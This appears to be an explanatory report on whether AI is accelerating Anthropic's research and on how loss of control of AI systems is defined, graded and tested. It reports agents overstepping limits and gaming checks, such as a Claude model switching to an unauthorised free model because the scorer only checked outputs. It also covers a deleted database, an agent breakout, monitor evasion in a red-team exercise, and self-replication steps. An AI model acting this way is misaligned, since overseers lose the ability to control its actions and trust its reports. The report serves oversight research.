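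The polls could still be useful for tracking change. The reported gain doubled in a few months, and if people exaggerated by the same factor both times, the true gain doubled too. But the exaggeration may be growing, because as AI makes low-value work easier, people do more of it, which widens the gap between how fast they work and how much they achieve. Anthropic could check this by asking the same staff METR's value questions each quarter, alongside the speed question they already answer.

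## Estimating whether progress has accelerated and how much is due to AI

Staff cannot reliably estimate how much AI speeds up their company, but an assessor can start by looking at the company's models instead. If models now improve more in a year than they used to, progress has accelerated. The assessor must then work out how much of the acceleration is due to AI, because more chips, more staff or one good idea could also have caused it. METR used this approach at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

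### How a capabilities index puts models on one scale

To compare recent progress with earlier progress, an assessor needs a scale that covers both weak and strong models, which no single benchmark does. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks, using a statistical model from educational testing that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The formula predicts each AI model's score on each benchmark:

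score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores, and each model's C is its place on the index. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so whoever builds the index must fix both, for instance by assigning values to two well-known models.

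Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. Models at 150, 160, 170 and 180 on the index would score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains on the benchmark shrink from 23 percentage points to 7 because fewer unsolved problems remain, even though each step on the index is ten points.

Any claim about acceleration depends on this assumption of equal spacing. If the builder misjudges how hard the newest benchmarks are, the same improvement may add more points at the top of the scale, making steady progress look like a speedup. The risk is greatest when few models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, because only those models link the two. Training compute offers a partial check. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling it adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that holds for both the strongest models and weaker ones, a point means much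 the same at both ends of the scale.

### From index scores to a rate of acceleration

The assessor can now plot each model's score against its date and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen break. The acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one. If a company's scores rose by 12 points a year before the break and 22.8 points a year after it, the acceleration is 22.8/12 = 1.9. An error in the earlier slope matters as much as an error in the later one. If the true rate before the break was 10 points a year, the acceleration would be 2.3, and if it was 14, the acceleration would be 1.6.

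A single jump can produce the same result. Suppose one unusually good model scores 10.8 points above the company's old trend, and later models improve at the old rate of 12 points a year. After a year the company has gained 22.8 points, or about two years of progress, just as it would have at 1.9 times its old speed. But after a single jump, the company will gain only 12 points in the following year, so the assessor needs scores from models that came after the jump.

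Noise can also make a straight trend look bent, and someone who picks the breakpoint after looking at the chart will often find such a bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against this by fitting several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper. It then compares how well each curve predicts data not used to fit it. In April 2026, three of the four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

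Epoch attributed that acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This is a change in the kind of model people build, so progress can speed up markedly without AI doing any more of the research. An acceleration in the index is therefore not by itself evidence of recursive self-improvement.

### What METR did at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would stop the pace from rising further. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

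METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw most of the data it had asked for. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, gains in algorithmic efficiency, and records attributing progress to particular employees. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. METR's full report came to about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted parts of it, so the public case relies largely on an index.

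That index is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold in a normal year. At 1.9 times the normal rate, it would grow 65-fold in a year (9^1.9), and at twice the normal rate, 81-fold.

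Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny adds that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its analysis choices. The low end of that range is well below the bottom of the 95% interval, so the choice of method can matter more than statistical noise. Quoting only "1.9 (1.5–2.8)" therefore makes the estimate look firmer than it is.

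NDTV reported that METR's team did not fully agree on the result, though most members accepted a figure of about two. They had not expected much acceleration, according to thezvi, and neither had Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula linked staff productivity to research speed. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People tend to interpret ambiguous data to fit their expectations, so the surprise makes the finding somewhat more credible, though it does not remove errors in the index itself.

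### How well the 1.9 holds up

The result depends heavily on the earlier period. Infobae notes that METR concedes growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The baseline average may also hide a change of pace. If Anthropic had gained 9 points a year for the first nine months of METR's baseline and 15 points a year for the last ten, the average would be about 12. A new rate of 22.8 points a year would then be 1.9 times the baseline average, but only 1.5 times the rate just before the break.

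Such a change is plausible because reasoning models arrived partway through the baseline. Their timing also makes it unlikely that METR just rediscovered the acceleration Epoch had found, since part of that acceleration is already in the rate METR used for comparison. METR also found that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two years. This helps check the choice of March 2024 as a starting point, but it does not help if the whole of 2023 to 2025 was slow.

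The strongest evidence against a single jump comes from unreleased models. thezvi concedes that, judging by released models alone, one could argue for a one-off step at Claude Mythos Preview and an unchanged rate otherwise. But METR also had scores for three newer internal models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. thezvi thinks these models rule out the single step. They are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published in the system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5.

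Three models from four months are still a small sample, and internal models are harder to date consistently because a company may finish training a model weeks or months before release. If an assessor dates older models by release and the newest by the end of training, the newest points move left on the chart and the later slope gets steeper. In the example above, stretching the 22.8-point gain over 14 months instead of 12 would cut the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.6. Publishing both dates for every model would let readers check whether this matters, even if the scores remained secret.

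When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, making the recent rise look too large, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case data from other developers may be a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress and 1.9 could be right. A test on new tasks that no developer had seen would help to decide between these explanations.

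An industry-wide trend can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had basically been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The total grew faster because Anthropic came to make up more of it. A chart of the industry's best models could steepen in the same way when a company whose models are improving faster takes the lead. Following a single company, as METR did, avoids that problem.

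METR's estimate also covers only part of what models do. The index favours tasks that a program or another language model can grade, and progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. If messy tasks were given half the weight and progress on them had continued at its old rate, the overall acceleration would be (1.9 + 1)/2 = 1.45. Since Anthropic's threshold refers to aggregate capabilities, somebody has to choose those weights. Automating more research tasks may also speed progress up again, in which case METR's figure would soon be too low.

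Scores may rise because a developer spends more on each attempt. An agent given ten hours on a problem will generally do better than the same agent given one hour. METR saw how much agents spent on sample tasks, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise in AECI is due to spending. Anthropic could score its old and new models again at the same cost per task. This would not fully separate the effect of spending from improvements in the models, because using a large budget productively is itself a skill that weaker models lack.

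Evidence from outside the benchmarks would help most. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. This avoids a weakness of benchmarks, since developers cannot tune a model to a discovery that nobody has made yet. But the number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking. Most of those people use released models, so a speedup inside Anthropic would be slow to show up in public records.

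### Ruling out compute and dividing up the rest

Training compute was the obvious alternative to AI as a cause, since larger training runs reliably produce better models. But compute can explain an acceleration only if it starts to grow faster. If it triples every year, it adds about seven points every year, which is already part of the old trend.

To explain the example's rise from 12 to 22.8 points a year, faster compute growth would have to supply the extra 10.8 points. At seven points per tripling, compute would have to grow about 16-fold a year instead of threefold. A change that large would be hard to miss for anyone with access to the company's training records. METR had such records and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

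This rules out one cause but leaves others. METR's statement concerns only the compute used for training, and companies also use compute for experiments. Revenue that grows tenfold a year can pay for many more experiments and researchers. Better data, or a good idea that happened to come in late 2025, may also have contributed. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI, but stressed that the figure was very uncertain. It also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since.

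An assessor could arrive at such a percentage in three ways. The first is to estimate the effect of every other cause and attribute the remainder to AI. This requires a complete list of causes, because the effect of any missing cause would be attributed to AI.

Another method is to trace particular advances to the people or AI systems that produced them. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview in the spring by interviewing the people involved. It concluded that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance" (quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details were sensitive. The finding fits METR's view of late 2025, since the research behind a model announced in April must have begun months earlier.

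But AI can speed up a result even when a person had the idea. Suppose a researcher thinks of a better training method unaided, and AI then writes the code and runs the trials in two weeks instead of eight. An interviewer who asks where the idea came from will credit the researcher, but AI has brought the result forward by six weeks. This may be why METR could credit AI with most of the acceleration and still conclude that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This account of METR's findings comes from a post on X by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, which ETV Bharat reproduced.

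The last way is to start from staff productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. It estimates that under a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they would have to work about eight times as fast. Greenblatt's formula from the previous section gives 3.5 times. These relationships also work in reverse. If AI multiplies Anthropic's progress by 1.6, as METR's central figures suggest, and each relationship follows a simple power law, then staff are working about 2.4 times as fast on Greenblatt's formula, 3 times on Redwood's estimate and 4.2 times on the AI Futures model.

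All three figures are far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October. They are close to the 2.5 that Kwa (2026) inferred from the volume of code, although Kwa's data came from an earlier quarter and others at METR disagreed with him. This agreement makes METR's guess of 80% more believable but cannot confirm it, because the same calculation with a share of 60% gives a staff speedup of 1.8 to 2.7, which is just as plausible.

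### What Anthropic had said about its own pace

Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration due to AI rose through 2026. In April it put the acceleration "well short" of a doubling. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, estimated a speedup by a factor of at least 1.5, according to thezvi, and the Haiku 5.5 card raised the estimate to 1.7.

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report,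 and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The criticism seems fair, because although a factor of 1.97 is less than two, no indicator in this field is accurate to within 2%, and a reader of the public report could easily have assumed a factor of 1.3.

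However, these figures measure different things, so they do not form a single upward trend. The August report compared Anthropic's pace with the pace it would have had without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR's 1.9 compares the pace with that of an earlier period and includes every cause. Anthropic's private estimate of nearly two in August therefore implied a larger effect from AI than METR's 1.9 in November, only part of which was due to AI.

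### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's acceleration test requires progress to be twice as fast as two baselines: the fastest pace Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, and the pace it would now expect without such help. Using METR's central numbers, the result is different for each baseline.

If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, it has added 0.72, and adding that to the old rate gives 1.72. But without AI, the other causes would still have added 0.18, so Anthropic's rate would have been 1.18, and AI has multiplied that by 1.9/1.18, or 1.61. This factor is smaller than 1.72 because AI has also multiplied the contribution of the other causes, which a comparison with the old rate alone ignores.

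Anthropic's test uses the whole 1.9 for the comparison with past progress, since a bare ratio of past to present includes all causes, and 1.61 for the comparison with progress without AI. Both are below two. The second comparison is much harder to pass, as can be seen by writing g for the measured acceleration and s for AI's share of the increase:

AI's factor = g / (1 + (1 − s)(g − 1))

| Measured acceleration | AI's factor if its share is 50% | If 80% | If 100% |
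|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.31 | 1.61 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 1.47 | 2.06 | 2.8 |
| 3.0 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 3.0 |

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it doubles the pace of progress only when the measured acceleration is at least 2.67, near the top of METR's interval. If AI accounts for 50%, it never doubles the pace, however large the measured acceleration, because the other causes alone would still leave progress more than half as fast. An error in AI's share can therefore matter more than an error in the slope, and METR had weaker evidence for the share.

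The calculation also mixes two periods, because the 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025 and the 80% describes October 2026. METR judged the pace in October 2026 to be about two, which would make AI's factor 2/1.2, or 1.67. On the central figures, Anthropic's observed pace had not met the test, but a result above two was well within the uncertainty.

Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence differently. After comparing her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already, according to thezvi. The policy's wording gives her reading considerable support. It requires only that the doubling be "plausibly" due in substantial part to automation, and METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The policy also applies if Anthropic expects a doubling but has not yet observed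 one. For example, if the pace rose to three times the old rate and AI's share to 90%, AI's factor would be 2.5. A company that expected this over the next year would already have met the numerical part of the test.

The test also requires that the trend look likely to lead to still greater acceleration. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress within 12 months, and thought there was a significant risk of faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it was not confident in its final view. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so others cannot judge it.

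Some readers extrapolated Anthropic's automation index. Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year, while thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such forecasts assume that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first. The index also covers only six months, and curves fitted to so short a period can give very different forecasts.

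On the day METR's assessment appeared, McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. Zinner reported that the company counted the acceleration test as met in November because of models it expected to build. It had warned in its share sale filing that it might soon meet the test.

Cotra and Anthropic thus reached the same verdict, but Anthropic's declaration is a forecast, which METR's measurement neither proves nor contradicts. The scores of later models can test it. If they fall back to the pre-2025 trend while AI agents do a growing share of the work, either the forecast was wrong or the other causes of progress have weakened enough to hide AI's contribution. To tell which, Anthropic would need to record the growth of its staff, experiments and training compute now, before it knows how the next models will score.

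## Deciding what counts as loss of control

Anthropic's acceleration test specifies a doubling of progress, so people who disagree about whether it has been met are applying the same threshold. Loss of control has no comparable threshold. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". The broadest reading includes a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails, while the narrowest excludes anything short of permanent damage.

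### The wording of the main definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where control could be regained, but only at extreme cost. The 2026 definition includes those cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase.

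The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, describes loss of control as a risk rather than an event. The risk is of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss need not last, and the word "or" means that losing any one of the three abilities is enough.

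California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, uses the term "loss of control" without defining it. Developers must report loss of control of a frontier model if it causes "death or bodily injury", as well as any harm from a "catastrophic risk". One such risk is that a model evades the control of its developer or user and, in a single incident, contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording and doesn't define the term either. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

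Both laws also cover one kind of incident in which nobody has been hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The clause exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A model that deceived its developer during a hacking test would probably not be exempt, because a hacking test isn't designed to elicit deception.

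None of these texts explains what control is, a gap that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds in much of the research literature. Perfect obedience can't be the standard, because no system can obey the command "Disobey me", an example from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). The EU's word "reliably" avoids this paradox but doesn't specify how often a system must follow instructions. An assessor also needs a record of how much control people had to begin with, because a company can't lose the ability to stop all its agents within an hour if it never had that ability.

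### Where the definitions part ways

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control mainly by whether people can regain control, while the American laws mostly define it by the harm that results. An incident can meet one test without meeting the other. If an AI system helped to release a pathogen and its operators shut it down the same afternoon, they would have regained control of the system while the epidemic spread. Conversely, a system could copy itself to servers that nobody has found and then do nothing harmful for a year. The report's definition would cover the hidden copies if they were hard enough to find, but the American laws would cover them only if the system had deceived its developer.

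People also can't tell whether recovery is possible until they try. During an incident, responders may not know whether the loss of control is temporary or permanent, so a definition based on recovery is hard to apply when they most need it.

The definitions barely cover how quickly control is lost. According to *Signals in the Noise*, early writing on AI safety mostly treated a system as either under human control or not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a gradual loss as most likely. The international definitions don't exclude a gradual loss, but the American laws make it hard to count. If a system caused $10 million of damage a week, the total would pass $1 billion in about two years, but a developer could argue that there had been no "single incident". Reporting deadlines also need a starting date, which a gradual loss may not have.

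Most of the definitions cover accidents as well as deliberate acts. The Singapore Consensus explicitly includes both, and the EU Code lists deception and power-seeking only as possible sources of the risk. The American laws use the word "evading", which is harder to apply to a malfunction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers only systems that seek power, though it accepts that an unpredictable system without goals could also escape control. Leaving intent out of the definition makes measurement easier, because an assessor can check what a system did without inferring why.

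Definitions also differ on how many systems can be involved. The International AI Safety Report refers to "one or more" systems, whereas the EU Code and the American laws refer to "a model". The singular wording still covers a thousand agents running on one model. But if agents from three companies interact and do damage together, each company might show that its own model still obeyed instructions.

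The hardest choice is whether to count control that people give up willingly. The 2025 International AI Safety Report distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because competitors are doing the same, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. The Singapore Consensus counts both. The 2026 report's definition is broad enough to include both, but the severe scenarios it discusses require AI systems to undermine oversight.

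### Three cases

Suppose an agent deletes files it had no permission to touch, and its operator stops it within an hour. In a second case, a developer's agents break into outside computers for several days before anyone notices, and the developer then shuts them down easily. In a third, a bank has let a general-purpose AI system decide who gets loans, and its remaining staff can no longer tell whether a decision is sound. They could switch the system off but not do its work themselves. Nobody is injured in any of these cases, and the damage is far below $1 billion.

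| Definition | Agent stopped within an hour | Agents undetected for days | Loan decisions nobody can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No | No, since regaining control was cheap | Only if taking the decisions back would be extremely costly or impossible |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | No | No, since there was a clear way back | Yes, if there is no clear way back |
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Yes | Arguably, since nobody can tell whether the system follows directions |
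| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Only if the agent deceived its developer and materially raised catastrophic risk | Only on the same condition | No |

The second case resembles the 2026 breakout of more than a thousand agents from a test environment. For days nobody was directing the agents or knew that they needed to, yet the case does not count as loss of control under two of the four rows because the agents were easy to shut down. Excluding it seems a mistake if the purpose is to learn how control fails. The developer had no clear way to regain control while it was unaware of the problem, and it may have been lucky that the agents did not use those days to make themselves harder to stop.

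The literal reading of the EU Code may be wrong. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) discuss two real events that would fit it. An AI system deleted a company's database after being told not to change anything, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They argue that the drafters did not mean to include such events, because the EU Code lists loss of control as a "systemic risk", and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market. Their argument is consistent with the EU Code's instruction to resolve doubts about its list of risks by considering the probability and severity of harm. On that reading, the first case does not count as loss of control, and the other two count only if their effects are large.

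No row gives a clear yes for the bank, and its troubles might go unrecorded under any of the definitions because the EU Code and the American laws place their duties on model developers. A developer may not know that a customer's staff can no longer check the model's work. Members of the public can report incidents in California and New York, but only those that meet the same definitions. To detect passive loss, somebody would have to examine the organisations that use AI, for example by planting errors among the bank's loan decisions and counting how many its staff found.

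### Too few events or too many

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition because it is narrow. Catastrophic cases need a different and more urgent response, so it makes sense for people planning that response to set lesser cases aside. But a narrow definition is of little use for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. If advanced agents have been in use for three years without a catastrophe, and the underlying rate is constant, the record is consistent with any rate up to about one a year (the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of years). A century without one would still be consistent with a rate of about one every 33 years. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because the systems keep changing.

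A broad definition can include too many minor events. A bill introduced in the US Senate by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control to include any case where an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. A large company might record thousands of such events a month, most of them as minor as an agent editing the wrong file, and a serious breakout would add only one to the total. The count could double because the agents became less obedient, because the company ran twice as many of them, or because it improved its logging.

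Dividing the number of events by hours of agent operation would correct for heavier use, and sorting events by severity would keep minor events from obscuring serious ones. Outsiders will not be able to make these adjustments from the American reports, because California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

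### Grading by severity and duration

Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose a scale with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further damage and to interrupt the harm already under way. The scale has three bands:

- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain.
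- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

They set the boundaries after reviewing 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Eight of the 12 fell into the middle band and four described extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss is $1.4 billion, which is the $1 billion that US officials used in 2011 to mark a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Each scenario's cost then gives its position on both axes:

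score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

Under this formula, an event costing $1.4 billion scores 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71, and extinction scores 100.

Stix and colleagues use the same cost to measure both severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on a diagonal line and the graph has only one dimension. Two separate measures could usefully distinguish the brief but destructive event from the harmless copies that nobody can find. With a single measure, the hidden copies would score almost nothing on either axis, although they are more clearly out of control than a system that causes an expensive blackout and then shuts down on command. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent and invite others to find better measures.

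The bands are also too wide to separate events that a measurement should distinguish. The middle band runs from $1.4 billion to $550 trillion, a factor of almost 400,000. The authors place every real event so far in Deviation, so the scale would currently put all the available data into one category. They conclude from the 12 scenarios that Deviation should not count as loss of control. The scenarios support this only weakly, because people who write about future disasters tend to choose large ones. The scenarios reflect what researchers fear, but they don't identify the smaller events that would help predict it.

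The Institute for Security and Technology instead uses warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrective measures do not work, and there is harm at scale "with limited containment options". Because some containment may still be possible, some Level 5 events would be only Bounded on the other scale. The incident management paper mainly distinguishes control that is extremely costly to regain from control that is impossible to regain, and notes that a permanent loss need not mean extinction. Three teams, each using a different one of these schemes, could give the same event three grades with no way to convert between them.

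A record of plain facts would be easier to agree on than a scale. For each event, a developer could record the time until somebody noticed, the time from then until the system stopped, the cost, the number of systems involved, and which safeguards failed. In the second case above, the first two entries might be four days and twenty minutes. Anyone could apply their own scale to the record, and it would remain useful if the definitions changed.

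### Whether near misses predict the severe case

The EU Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Developers who sign the Code agree to consider near misses when they identify risks, and to reassess their safety framework if these suggest that a risk has become unacceptable. The fixed deadlines for notifying the authorities apply to serious incidents. For example, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

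A near miss is an event that could have led to disaster, but "could have" is vague. People can imagine a way for almost any unauthorised action to end badly. Air traffic controllers can record every time two aircraft come closer than a set distance, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent threshold for AI agents. One workable rule might be to count an event as a near miss if only one safeguard was left when the system stopped.

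Even a precise count of common failures might not predict severe ones. Suppose a disaster requires an agent to exceed its permissions, avoid detection and resist shutdown. If each happens independently in one run out of 100, a million runs will produce 10,000 agents that exceed their permissions, 100 that also avoid detection, and one that also resists shutdown. An assessor could then estimate the rate of disasters from the rates of the more common failures. But an agent that understands one safeguard may well understand the others. If half of the agents that got past each safeguard also got past the next, the same 10,000 would lead to 2,500 disasters. A developer that counted only agents exceeding their permissions would miss this difference, which would show up long before the millionth run if the developer recorded how far each agent got.

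Such records would still come from today's systems. According to the International AI Safety Report, severe loss of control would require much greater capabilities than these systems have, and more sophisticated use of those capabilities against oversight. The Singapore Consensus likewise treats current evidence as about particular component capabilities, not full loss of control. Most of today's near misses may be blunders, and a company that eliminated them might still know little about a system that planned to evade oversight.

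The objection is a good reason not to treat a low count as reassurance, but a weaker reason not to treat a high count as a warning, because a safeguard that a blundering agent gets past will probably not stop a capable one. Stix and colleagues make a similarly limited claim, that some contained events may be "canaries in the coal mine".

If a company detects fewer violations over time, its agents may be behaving better or hiding violations better. The company can estimate how many violations it misses by staging some itself. If its monitors catch 18 of 20 staged violations and detect 90 real ones, it can estimate that about 100 real ones occurred. This assumes that real violations are no better hidden than staged ones, which is least likely to be true of the most dangerous systems.

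## Testing for loss of control before it happens

An incident record covers only what agents have already done. To judge whether something worse could happen, assessors usually look at a system's capability, its propensity, and what its surroundings would allow. *Landmark new METR report* (80,000 Hours, 2026) explains that METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, treats these as means, motive and opportunity. A "motive" here can be a tendency that training has produced, even if the system doesn't want anything.

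Serious loss of control generally requires means, motive and opportunity, so a developer can argue that a system is safe by showing that just one of them is almost absent. According to 80,000 Hours, until 2026 developers could rely on agents lacking the means, because agents were too unreliable to carry out a plan to escape control. But the three are not independent, since a more capable agent will also find opportunities that a weaker one would miss.

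### What METR found inside four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how staff used those models. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge or permission.

METR assessed means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and evidence of what agents already did at the companies. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours describes one case in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could. It made no money in any of four runs.

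METR also asked Anthropic's best internal models to tell 16 effective strategies for defeating the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, and the models did little better than chance. This is reassuring, but 32 items make a small test. A model that guessed would get 22 or more right only about 2.5% of the time, so an evaluator might reasonably require a score of 22 before ruling out luck. A model that was right 60% of the time would average about 19, so it would usually score below 22 and look as if it were guessing.

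To assess motive, METR relied mainly on real incidents. Its report includes 44, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded what its user wanted and how much it did to conceal this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use GPT-3.5 through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. The agent noted that the scorer checked only the outputs, then found a different model online that it could use for free. An agent that looks for extra resources whenever it runs short has a reason to start a small rogue deployment, even without a lasting ambition of its own. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action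 to gain long-term power.

METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks, which place a model in invented situations and count how often it misbehaves. That seems right, since a model may behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because the scenario encourages it. Incidents are real events, but nobody knows how many uneventful runs took place alongside them, so they don't give a rate of misbehaviour.

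To assess opportunity, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue model and testing the software that monitors the company's agents. He got past the existing monitors with modest effort. However, METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors can read a model's reasoning and would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could have read his notes. He estimated that a rogue Claude would be caught within days or at most weeks. Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses he found. METR did not run this exercise at the other three companies, so it had less direct evidence about their monitoring.

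METR concluded that agents at the companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This conclusion is more useful than a benchmark score because it is about a specific event at specific companies. But "plausibly" is a judgement rather than a measured probability, and a second team with the same evidence might choose a different word. The reassuring half of the conclusion also depends on the company noticing something and investigating.

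### Whether a model could copy itself

A model that could copy itself to computers nobody knew about would be hard to switch off, so self-replication is among the capabilities evaluators watch most closely. AISI tests for it with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations covering the separate steps of obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping the copy running. Tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and renting a cloud provider's machines. AISI simulates outside services where it can.

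On 11 of these evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running.

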